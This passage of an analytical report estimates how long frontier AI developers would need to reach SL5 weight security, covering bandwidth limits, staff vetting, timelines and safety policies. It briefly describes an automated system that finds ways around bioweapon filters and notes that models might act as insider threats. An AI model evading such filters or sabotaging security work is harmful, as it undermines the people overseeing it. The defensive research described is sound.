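Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and the limit is 10 megabits a second, slower than most home internet connections. A thief using the whole connection without interruption would need about 18.5 days to copy them. At 1 megabit a second, the copy would take about 185 days. If the file were a tenth of the size, as RAND allows for, those times would fall to about two days and 18.5 days. To make the smaller copy take a year, the company would have to set the limit at about 50 kilobits a second, roughly the speed of a 1990s telephone modem.

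Text is so compact that even a slow connection can carry a lot of it. One megabit per second can carry about 20,000 English words per second, which would probably be enough for a company's own researchers but not for hundreds of millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less, such as leaving out the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only its final answer. Images, video and detailed measurements of a model's inner workings would use up the bandwidth much faster, so the systems that need them may have to move into the enclave.

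### Why the same limit obstructs training across several sites

The draft standard requires each enclave to be in a single physical facility and prohibits direct network connections between enclaves. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to train one model in several places at once.

When many chips train a model together, each group of chips works on different data and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then combine their results so that they all continue from the same weights. An uncompressed set of changes contains one value for each weight, so it is about as large as the model. In the 2-terabyte example, sending one set at 10 megabits a second would take 18.5 days, and a training run may need many thousands of these exchanges. Even if the changes were compressed a hundredfold, each exchange would still take more than four hours.

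Raising the limit would defeat its purpose, because a connection fast enough to send a full set of changes every minute could also send out the whole model in a minute. The hardware restricts only the amount of data and can't distinguish a legitimate update from a stolen copy.

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could get around this by carrying the updates between sites once a day on encrypted storage devices. This might suit reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from its scores, because different sites could run the attempts separately. But every trip would take a model-sized package out of the building, which RAND's limit on the size of storage devices leaving the isolated network seems to rule out.

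Unless someone finds a better method, the largest secure training run will have to fit in the largest secure facility. Strictly, that means one building, but the biggest AI sites are campuses, so it would help a great deal if neighbouring buildings could count as a single facility. Either way, a developer would need to concentrate a huge amount of power and cooling at one shielded site, and couldn't make up for a delay by spreading the work over smaller ones.

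### What happened when Anthropic tried

The *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals with dated updates from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, records that the company had begun two ambitious security research projects by April 2, 2026. One was a mock research environment for testing how extreme security, including an isolated network, would affect the company's work.

Anthropic delayed the project almost at once, moving the first phase's deadline on May 5 from May 15 to September 30 so that it could put the staff and money into more general security improvements. It said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within the next one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. Anthropic formed this opinion before it had finished a prototype, but it knows its own systems better than any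 outsider does and had little to gain from publishing the doubt.

On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built a prototype of its main research systems as they might look under extreme security, and had explored which of the necessary system changes had the longest lead times. Most of the effort went into running the kinds of work it actually does in the prototype, to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. It had also listed the security controls it would need and begun introducing them.

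The prototype didn't have matching physical security, because Anthropic gave priority to other work. It therefore provides very little evidence about whether the design could stop a top state attacker, and none about how long a shielded building would take. It also tested only selected work, which is much easier than moving a whole company onto an isolated network. Anthropic measured the lost productivity but hasn't published the results, so other developers can't yet use them to decide whether the loss is acceptable.

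The project gives a rough idea of how long the first step takes, since a well-funded developer needed about six months, including the delay, to go from choosing the project to a prototype without the physical protection. Other companies could be faster if Anthropic shared its list of slow systems. Anthropic now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", which fits RAND's view that this is the easier case. It has announced no similar plan for training. In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its models could fully automate the work of large research teams, including in AI, which is the situation the SL5 standard is mainly meant for.

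## Why does a vetted workforce take years?

Even in a shielded building with an isolated network, people have to sign the code that runs in a weight enclave, approve the storage devices that leave it and repair the machines inside. A state that recruits one of these people, or plants an agent among them, may be able to steal the weights without breaking any encryption.

Some insiders are forced to spy. In the essay for IFP, Nevo lists extortion among the threats to AI companies' staff. A foreign service might threaten an engineer's parents, for example, years after the engineer honestly passed a background check. A company therefore has to keep watching for changes after it hires someone, and arrange the work so that one person acting alone can't do much damage.

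### Five levels of trust

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues give every position in a company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access the job gives to protected models and critical security systems. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers weight custodians, the people trusted with the weights. A separate framework document sets the exact boundaries between levels.

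| Level | Vetting | What staff must accept |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed disclosure form | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and with references | Also giving notice of travel, and needing a second person's approval for critical operations |
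| SenL-5 | The form and interviews | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company |

The form imitates the SF-86, the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring reveals a warning sign. Monitoring at the lowest levels consists of occasional criminal-record checks and account audits, while at SenL-5 the company closely tracks what custodians do on the protected systems.

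SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, but they must escort everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting repair technicians. Two authorised people must be in the rooms at all times. Two people must also approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce joint approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. A spy would then have to recruit a colleague or deceive one in the same room.

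These rules require a lot of staff. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for illness and holidays. The draft may also require far more SenL-5 staff than the word "custodian" suggests, because the protected rooms include every office connected to the isolated network. A researcher who works in one of those offices needs either SenL-5 or a constant escort, so a company with a thousand such researchers might have to put most of them through its strictest vetting. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a June 2026 revision of one of the draft's rules, focuses on people with unescorted access to the weight enclaves, which should be a much smaller group.

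### How long a government clearance takes

The US government already vets people who handle secrets this valuable, so its clearance system is the natural alternative. Applicants at private companies waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to official 2026 figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation took 97, and adjudication, in which officials decide whether to trust the applicant, took 126. A Secret clearance, the level below, took 197 days.

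Government-wide figures look better, partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. By that measure, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projects 146 days for Top Secret-level cases in the spring of 2026, down from 201 a year earlier. The council, which oversees reform of the system, is aiming for 75 days.

Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found errors in 86 percent of the timeliness data it checked and concluded that much of the data for 2020 to 2024 had understated the wait. Officials told the auditors they had corrected the main error from fiscal year 2025 onwards, so the recent improvement is probably real. The improvement may not last, because the backlog of investigations is growing again. It rose from 98,000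 cases in January 2026 to either 121,000 or 152,000 by mid-year, depending on which of the council's two reports is right.

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, but a Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average. An employee who applied on the day of the decision would, on average, get it two months too late. The core staff need their clearances by the deadline, so they have to apply before the decision. Eight months is still much shorter than the wait for a new chip or a grid connection, and a few thousand AI employees wouldn't overwhelm the clearance system, which already monitors about 984,000 private-sector workers.

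About 80 percent of the workers the government vets can start before their full investigation is finished, on a preliminary decision based on quick checks, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That may be fine for most office jobs, but a trained foreign agent is likely to have a clean record and pass the quick checks. Thiergart and colleagues also permit provisional access, provided the company adds other safeguards in the meantime.

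However, a company can't get clearances for its staff on request. The government grants them to people who need classified information or hold sensitive positions, and most AI research is neither classified nor government work. The company would first need a classified contract or some new legal arrangement, and the 243 days start only after that.

### What a private employer can't do

A company that vets its own staff has fewer ways to investigate them than the government does. The government now uses continuous vetting, which automatically checks both government and public records. Private investigators can use only the sources that the law opens to them. A 1988 federal law also bars most private employers from giving their staff lie-detector tests, but it exempts the government, and US intelligence agencies routinely use the tests.

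Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes another obstacle in California, where most of the leading US developers have their headquarters. Under state law, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. This is a sensible protection for ordinary job applicants, but it could also show a planted agent what the investigators had noticed. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

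The government could solve part of this problem by keeping the sensitive findings to itself and telling the company only whether it recommends giving someone access. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave several agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies, which might include help with vetting. That deadline passed in early October. On November 30, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility.

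Nevo thinks proper screening of AI staff may need exceptions to employment law, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The commission requires companies that run nuclear power plants to investigate people's backgrounds and arrange a psychological assessment before giving them unescorted access. Colleagues and supervisors must then watch for worrying behaviour, and federal law provides for checks against FBI criminal records. So private employers can vet their staff much more deeply when the law requires it. The threats are less comparable, because a power plant doesn't normally face a billion-dollar operation to copy its files.

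Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the closest that private vetting can feasibly come to a government clearance, but leave open whether it can ever be good enough for SL5. In its June revision, the SL5 Task Force calls vetting at the highest levels "an active area of research" and describes two ways to do it. A formal government partnership would give the strongest assurance but might require new legal powers. A company could instead adopt the five levels by itself, though information from the government would help a great deal.

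Even government vetting misses some spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow. A private company with fewer legal powers seems unlikely to catch agents like him reliably. Government vetting would probably help a developer catch more of them, but the developer would still need the two-person rule for those who get through.

### Staff who don't fit the clearance system

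In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart explained why she thought the usual government methods might not work for AI companies. Her assessment was informal and based on her dealings with the companies, and she offered no survey or measurements to support it.

Her first concern was that a very high proportion of the technical staff are not US citizens, and that companies may be unable to replace some of them. The government normally gives clearances only to citizens. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That is consistent with her view, but it isn't a count of non-citizens, because the group includes many naturalised citizens and some Americans who studied abroad.

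Companies saw in June 2026 how suddenly they could lose these employees' work. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person, even one inside the United States, use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls after 18 days.

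Just Security recommends technology control plans, which defence and semiconductor companies have used for decades. Such a plan gives most foreign employees the access they need and isolates the few jobs that require a government licence. Employers vet people for conduct and contacts, such as regular travel to a hostile country or business ties there, instead of treating nationality as proof of risk. Chinese nationals are the hardest case, because the licence exceptions for partner countries don't cover them. Each licence application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides.

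Thiergart also considered clearances too slow for the industry. They have become faster since she spoke, but eight months is still a long time to keep a new researcher away from the work they were hired to do. She expected strict compartments, where people see only the information their job requires, to reduce productivity more than companies could tolerate. That is plausible, since a researcher who can't see another team's results may repeat its failed experiments. But compartments also limit how much one spy can steal, and without figures for the lost productivity, nobody can say how strict they should be.

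Her last concern was that engineers wouldn't move to remote sites to work beside the data centres. The protected city offices in the draft standard would avoid that problem if the company can secure their long links to the data centres.

### What money can and can't speed up

A company with enough money can hire guards and security contractors within months. It can also recruit people who already know how intelligence services operate. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. Moving someone the government already trusts can be very quick. Transfers within the US War Department, for example, take about two days. These recruits can design and run a security programme, but they can't replace the researchers who understand the models.

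It takes longer to build an insider-threat programme, which looks for signs that a trusted employee has become a danger. Thiergart and colleagues want it to include computer security, personnel security, human resources, lawyers and the people who guard the buildings. Personnel records can help because they may show conflicts with colleagues, which often come before some kinds of insider crime, but using them raises privacy problems that the lawyers have to settle first.

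The people running the programme also have to learn what normal behaviour looks like. Suppose a company monitors 2,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and its software wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones each month. Investigators would get about 20 false alarms a month, or 240 a year, and might still miss the spy. They can reduce that number with experience, but if they treat innocent people badly in the meantime, employees may stop reporting foreign contacts or asking for help when someone threatens them. A fair guess is that it takes one to two years to get from the first plans to a programme that works well, though it could take longer if the company has to wait for a change in the law.

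Employees need time to change their habits too. Researchers used to working alone at midnight would have to bring a cleared colleague. They would also have to report trips abroad and refuse to let someone they know through a secure door. A company can teach these rules in a day, but people under deadline pressure tend to fall back on old habits, so they need to practise long before a state attacker tests them.

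A company can start the slow parts without imposing the full daily burden. For example, it could vet its core staff years before it makes them work in pairs. Employees would still have to disclose private details for a protection the company might never activate, and some would refuse or fail the screening. If one of them is the only person who understands a critical system, the company needs to find out early enough to train a replacement.

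## How long would the whole programme take, and could it be hurried?

A company can vet its staff while builders put up the walls and engineers design the chips, so reaching SL5 takes much less time than doing each step in turn. Published estimates of the total range from about one year to five. All are judgements, because nobody has built an SL5 facility for frontier AI.

### The published estimates

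The longest estimate, up to five years for some of the necessary research and development, is second-hand. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) said that RAND's interim report had suggested it. Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, didn't know whether the figure was right and hoped it wasn't. RAND's full report, published a few months after the talk, gives no figure more specific than "years".

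Sella Nevo, the report's first author, discussed it that August in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The interview lists seven priority measures, from a full list of 167, that a company could carry out within about a year. The seven include cutting the number of people who can read the weights and hiring skilled teams to attack the company's own defences. A company that did all seven would still be well short of SL5.

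Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a longer but less precise estimate in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter says the infrastructure for protecting weights "probably takes many years of lead times", because new hardware and cluster designs need several rounds of building and testing. Aschenbrenner argued that if human-level AI might arrive in three or four years, the crash effort had to start immediately.

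Nevo wrote in a 2025 essay for IFP that if US security depended tomorrow on protecting AI from hostile states, the country would be "years away" from being able to do it. The essay proposes a two-to-three-year national effort that includes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites, then full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Because each stage has to wait for the one before, two to three years looks short for finishing a full-scale data centre, though more plausible for the tools and the pilots.

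In May 2025, Thiergart described the SL5 Task Force's goal as giving US developers the option of SL5 within three years, and ideally sooner. She thought the work needed to happen in one to two years and that the field was "probably about three years late". These figures don't quite fit together, because a three-year programme needed in one to two years would be only one or two years late, and a three-year delay implies a programme of four or five years. She was speaking informally, so the difference may not mean much.

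By March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues published the draft standard, the goal had become 2028 or 2029. The later date allows about a year and a half more than the talk did. The draft allows six months for activation. The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that houses the task force, gives three to six months in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

The shortest estimate comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which covers the security side of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply during 2027. In the scenario, the leading US and Chinese projects each take about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5 for model weights, with top-priority government help and AI systems that are better at cybersecurity than any human.

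Dean also sets a narrower target than the SL5 Task Force does. The defence must have a 95 percent chance of stopping a top state attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. A 2-terabyte file couldn't leave in that time through a connection slower than about 3 megabits a second, so a hardware limit on outgoing data would provide much of the protection. Protecting research ideas to the same level takes the US project until 2028, even though it cuts the number of people who know them from about 2,000 to 100.

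Dean polled security professionals at AI security workshops, and they tended to think SL5 would need top-priority government help and more than six months. That answer is consistent with both a 12-month estimate and a five-year one.

| Date | Source | Estimate | What it covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish, citing RAND's interim report | Up to 5 years | Some of the research and development | None given |
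| 2024 | RAND | "Years" | Some measures on the SL5 list | No new science needed |
| 2024 | Aschenbrenner | "Many years" | Infrastructure for protecting weights from states | Government help |
| April 2025 | Dean | About 12 months | Going from SL3 to SL5 for weights | Top-priority government effort and superhuman AI |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Within 3 years, ideally 1 to 2 | The ability to deploy SL5 | Industry and government work together |
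| 2025 | Nevo, for IFP | 2 to 3 years | The ability to reach SL5 | A national programme led by the White House |
| March 2026 | Thiergart and colleagues | By 2028 or 2029, plus 6 months | The ability to reach SL5, then activation | Long-lead work starts now |

Apart from Dean's scenario, these estimates range from roughly two to five years, and three is a sensible middle estimate. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone in the table either worked on RAND's study or built on it. Aschenbrenner calls it the best public resource on the subject, and Dean starts from its five levels. If RAND's experts misjudged what SL5 requires, the later estimates probably share the mistake.

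### When developers expect to need it

Developers' own forecasts of automated AI research, the situation SL5 is mainly meant for, leave less time than that. Anthropic considers early 2027 plausible. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

No estimate in the table is short enough to meet Anthropic's date, which is only weeks or months away. OpenAI's date is closer to the SL5 Task Force's schedule, but still too early. If a developer gained the ability to reach SL5 on the first day of 2028 and began activation that day, the six months of activation would end in July, about four months after OpenAI's target. If the ability came at the end of 2029, activation would end in mid-2030, more than two years after that target. The Institute for Security and Technology also expects that, on the default path, automated AI research will probably arrive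 before SL5.

Both companies could be wrong about their dates. AI developers have commercial reasons to sound confident, and a model that can do a researcher's job in a test may take longer to become worth a billion-dollar theft. If OpenAI's target slipped by two years, to March 2030, most of the task force's range would be early enough. Planning on that would be risky, since a developer has little reason to publish a forecast it expects to be wrong.

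Anthropic aims to finish a broad hardening of its internal systems against theft and tampering by July 1, 2027. That project is less ambitious than SL5, but it would still finish several months after the earliest date the company gives for automated research.

### A worked example

Suppose new chips take 36 months, buildings 24, staff 12 and software 24, and a company starts all four on the same day. When the last one is finished, the company needs six more months to test everything together. These durations are round numbers chosen to illustrate which delays matter, but they are broadly in line with the evidence on chips, buildings and staff.

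The critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, runs through the chips and then the testing, and takes 42 months. The software could finish a year late without delaying the project, and finishing it early wouldn't shorten the project. If AI made software development five times faster, the software would be ready in about five months, 31 months before the chips.

The company could instead keep its existing chips and write verified software to make up for some of what the chips lack, such as fused kernels that it has proved can't leak the weights. Suppose this takes 30 months. The total then falls to 36 months, with the software on the critical path. If AI makes writing the verified software five times faster, that work takes six months, the buildings become the slowest task, and the total falls to 30 months. Most of the speed-up doesn't shorten the project, because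 the total would also be 30 months if the software took 24.

| Plan | Slowest task before testing | Total | Ready, if work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Chips, 36 months | 42 months | July 2030 |
| New chips, with software five times faster | Chips, 36 months | 42 months | July 2030 |
| Existing chips and verified software | Verified software, 30 months | 36 months | January 2030 |
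| Existing chips, with verified software five times faster | Buildings, 24 months | 30 months | July 2029 |

None of these plans would be ready by March 2028. To meet that date, the company would have had to start the slowest plan in September 2024 and the fastest in September 2025. The faster plans also offer less protection, since verified software can't stop someone from physically probing a chip.

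The 30-month plan is also more easily delayed. The buildings and the rest of the software both take 24 months, so a delay in either delays the whole programme. If each has a 70 percent chance of finishing on time, and the causes of delay are unrelated, the chance that both will is only 49 percent. In the 42-month plan, either could finish a year late without delaying the programme.

Joint testing comes last because some flaws appear only in the complete system. For example, one team might add a cable for temperature sensors that bypasses another team's limit on outgoing data. Testers can't spend years and a billion dollars looking for such flaws, but in the 80,000 Hours interview Nevo describes a way to imitate a richer attacker. The company gives the attack team some working passwords and the design of the security system. It might also give the team three "cards", each of which lets it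 get past one obstacle as if it were exploiting an unknown software flaw. If the team then reaches the weights, the company can't dismiss the result because of this help, since a top state would have had the same advantages.

A serious flaw could send the project back to the builders or the chipmaker, and the example includes no time for that. Aschenbrenner's point about repeated rounds of building and testing suggests at least one such setback is likely.

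Under the SL5 Task Force's target, a company would have six months to switch on SL5, and six months of joint testing would use up all of that time. Much of the testing therefore has to happen before the company decides to switch it on, in real buildings and with the people who will work there.

### Is it better to wait for faster AI?

For software, a reasonable argument can be made for waiting. Suppose next year's AI will write software five times as fast as a company can today. A 24-month project that starts now and continues at today's pace would finish in month 24, while the same project started a year from now would take less than five months and finish in month 17.

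More generally, if a task takes T months today and will go s times faster after a wait of w months, waiting finishes it sooner than working at today's pace if w is less than T × (1 − 1/s). For a 24-month task and a fivefold speed-up, the company could wait up to 19 months and still finish sooner. If AI doesn't speed up a task, such as a chip order or a request for power, s is 1 and the formula gives zero, so by this formula there is no reason to delay it.

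The comparison also slightly understates the benefit of starting early, because a company that starts now can switch to the better AI when it arrives. After a year, the company would have half the work left, which the new AI would finish in 2.4 months. The project would end in month 15, about two months before one that waited for the better AI. Whether two months are worth a year of engineers' salaries depends on whether the software is on the critical path, which it isn't in the 42-month plan.

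The argument has become stronger since 2025, when Nevo wrote in an essay for IFP that Google and Microsoft said AI wrote as much as 30 percent of their code. As of the end of 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading developers. Nevo wanted government research programmes to develop tools that rewrite insecure software while keeping its functions, and AI can now do much of that work.

AI can also help with formal verification, in which engineers specify precisely what a program must never do and then prove mathematically that it never does it. A small, separate program checks the proof line by line. This suits AI well because the checker will reject every bad proof, however many a model produces. Proofs that once needed scarce specialists become much cheaper, and companies can verify software they would previously only have tested.

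Automation has already made some security testing much faster. Anthropic built an automated system that searches for ways around the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In Anthropic's comparison with outside researchers who had attacked the same filters for rewards, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 combinations of question and filter and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the humans took weeks to months. Fooling a filter is very different from breaking into a shielded data centre, but the result suggests that a company could considerably shorten the software part of joint testing.

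A proof covers only what engineers thought to include. They may prove that a program never writes the weights to its output, but an attacker may still learn something from the machine's power use. There is also too much code to verify all of it. Nevo writes that leading developers can have up to billions of lines, so a company would have to move the weights into a small protected system and verify only that system.

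AI could speed up some hardware work, because chip designers spend much of their time writing and checking code. If it took a year off the chips in the example, the total would fall from 42 months to 30. But the chipmaker must first agree to the request, and the factory will need about as long as before to make the chips. AI also can't shorten a company's wait in a utility's queue or the year needed to observe a new employee's behaviour.

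### Attackers have the same tools

A company that waits for better AI also gives attackers time to get it. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most of the world's servers use. Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic says it has already seen coordinated and sophisticated attempts to misuse its systems for espionage.

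Nevo expects attackers to benefit from AI first, because they can try a new tool immediately, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and install it on critical systems without breaking them. Developers have a large advantage, though, because they can use their own strongest models before anyone else. They also have their systems' source code, which helps them find flaws before outsiders do. It is hard to say which side will benefit more. But defences planned in 2026 will face the attackers of 2029, so developers will have to use some of the time that AI saves to meet a higher standard.

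A late sprint would also depend on the models that SL5 is supposed to contain, and those models might act as insider threats. A company that asked such a model to write its security software would have to check the work independently. Formal proofs would help, as long as people wrote the requirements and the company trusts the proof checker. Code without such proofs would need slower human review, or review by a second model that the company has better reasons to trust.

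### What a crash programme could buy

Money can shorten some of the physical work. A company can pay for two designs at once and drop the worse one, or pay a builder to work through the night. It can also buy a site that already has power, which may save the most time.

Money alone probably isn't enough. Aschenbrenner cites a senior security expert who thought that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it could probably still succeed after an all-out private effort to protect them. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft down to single digits. This is one unnamed person's opinion, but it agrees with RAND's view that companies will probably need help from the national security community, and with the answers in Dean's polls.

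Governments can also remove delays that no company controls. Thiergart suggested offering developers cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations if they reach a certain security level. The exemptions could save months. Cheaper power wouldn't speed up the project, though an earlier grid connection would. She also thought there was no time to build a domestic supply chain, so even a crash programme would use foreign parts and rely on other safeguards to compensate.

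*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for a new data centre designed for security from the start, alongside intelligence operations to disrupt rival countries' AI projects. Successful sabotage might delay a rival's use of stolen weights, but it wouldn't finish the data centre any sooner, and it could easily encourage the rival to attack first.

Building something simpler may be the most promising way to save time. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe how they designed a data centre to withstand state attackers. They used a method from safety engineering, identifying the losses to prevent before considering particular threats. They then listed the steps the facility had to perform and cut every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking and very few people on site, and it allows for late answers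 and intermittent service. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

Each cut removes work from the schedule. With hardly anyone on site, the company has fewer people to vet. Software that never changes needs verifying only once, and without a network there are no long-distance links to protect. This approach helps explain why RAND believes developers can already build SL5 facilities for running finished models. But few commercial customers would accept such a service.

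A small facility of this kind could still be useful in an emergency. Nevo proposes that the government's pilot sites also shelter models found, after training, to need much stronger protection. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in its model could move the model there, delete the other copies and keep using it in a limited way. But it would have to stop training the model or continue training it with weaker protection, and an attacker might already have a copy.

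### Starting the slow work first

RAND normally advises companies to put one security level firmly in place before spending heavily on the next, because each level costs much more than the last. But if a company has to climb several levels within a few years, RAND advises it to identify the measures at the higher levels that take longest and start them while it is still working on the lower levels.

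In the example, if the company spent two years completing SL3 and SL4 before it ordered any SL5 chips, the 42-month plan would take 66 months. Starting both together would keep it at 42, provided the company has enough people. Staff are a constraint. Nevo said in 2024 that the field had an enormous need for people who understand cyber and physical security, and engineers who are planning a data centre for 2030 can't spend the same hours fixing today's weak passwords.

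The slow work needs relatively few security staff at first. A small team can list the chip requirements, reserve a site with power and decide which rooms will need shielding, while most of the staff work on the measures that Nevo considered feasible within a year. The company can leave much of the software until later, when AI will probably do it faster, but some of it must start early because the chip designers need to know what the software will handle and what the hardware must do.

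Aschenbrenner adds that a gradual start would disrupt research less. He expects the US government to demand extreme security eventually, and thinks a company that started from nothing then would lose far more productivity than one that had tightened its rules in stages.

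## Where did developers stand in 2025, and where do they stand now?

Slow security work competes with a company's other projects for money and people, so it matters what the company has promised and when the promise takes effect. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that tied stronger security to capability thresholds.

Developers publish their security policies but few details of their defences, because those details would help attackers. The public evidence is therefore much better on what they promised than on what they built.

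### What the 2025 policies promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Unlike RAND's security levels, ASLs also cover how customers may use a model, and the numbers on the two scales don't match exactly. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers, ASL-3 should protect the weights against non-state attackers, and ASL-4 should protect them against state attackers.

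| If a model could | Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 security |
| Substantially speed up the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4 security, with details to follow |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment |
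| Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and possibly something stronger |

The last row comes closest to the situation SL5 is meant for. Anthropic hadn't yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve. It promised to identify the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. In principle, the company could have finished writing the requirements for security against state attackers shortly before it had to meet them.

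Nevo harshly criticized DeepMind and OpenAI in a 2025 essay for IFP. Nevo wrote that DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, though SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI, according to the essay, had not committed to any concrete security measure, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

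Both criticisms are mostly fair but incomplete. DeepMind's February 2025 policy did recommend only about SL2 for that threshold, but it recommended about SL3 for models that substantially accelerated AI research and about SL4 for models that could fully automate it. DeepMind addressed these recommendations to the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. OpenAI's April 2025 policy listed several kinds of security control, such as managing who has access, without tying them to a RAND level. OpenAI hadn't yet written a security standard for its highest capability level, Critical, but promised to halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had one.

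So none of the three companies promised SL5 at any threshold, and the strongest protection any of them described was roughly the level below.

### Why a threshold starts the work too late

Under a capability threshold, a developer must add protections when a model reaches a given capability. This works for protections that a company can add in weeks, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, but not for a shielded building or a new generation of chips, which take much longer.

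Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic ran its full set of tests when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. "Notably more capable" meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency) or six months of accumulated improvements in how to train and prompt the model. With tests this frequent, Anthropic should learn within months that a model has crossed a threshold, but the SL5 plans in the worked example above took 30 to 42 months.

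A company can give itself more time by setting an earlier warning threshold. Anthropic also had one, which was whether a model could independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that threshold.

Suppose a company needs SL5 once its models can handle projects that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and sets such an alarm at four-hour tasks. After the alarm, the length of task that models can handle must grow fortyfold before the company needs SL5, which takes about 5.3 doublings. If it doubles every six months, the company gets 32 months of warning, enough for the 30-month plan but not for the 42-month one. If it doubles every four months, the company gets 21 months, not enough for either.

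At that faster pace, an alarm would give 42 months of warning only if it were triggered when models could complete tasks of about seven minutes. I doubt many boards would approve a shielded data centre on that evidence.

The tests have also become harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. By August it was less confident still. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

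Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This is a sensible guard against wishful thinking, but it doesn't provide any more time to build the necessary security.

The original answer to the timing problem was to pause until protections were ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from a research organisation that studies AI governance, recalls that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. In theory, this solves the problem, but for SL5 the pause could last three years, during which competitors might carry on. A company that easily promised such a long pause when the threshold looked distant will find it much harder to keep that promise once the threshold is near.

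### What changed in 2026

Anthropic dropped the unconditional version of that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. The policy puts protection against state attackers in the second group, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

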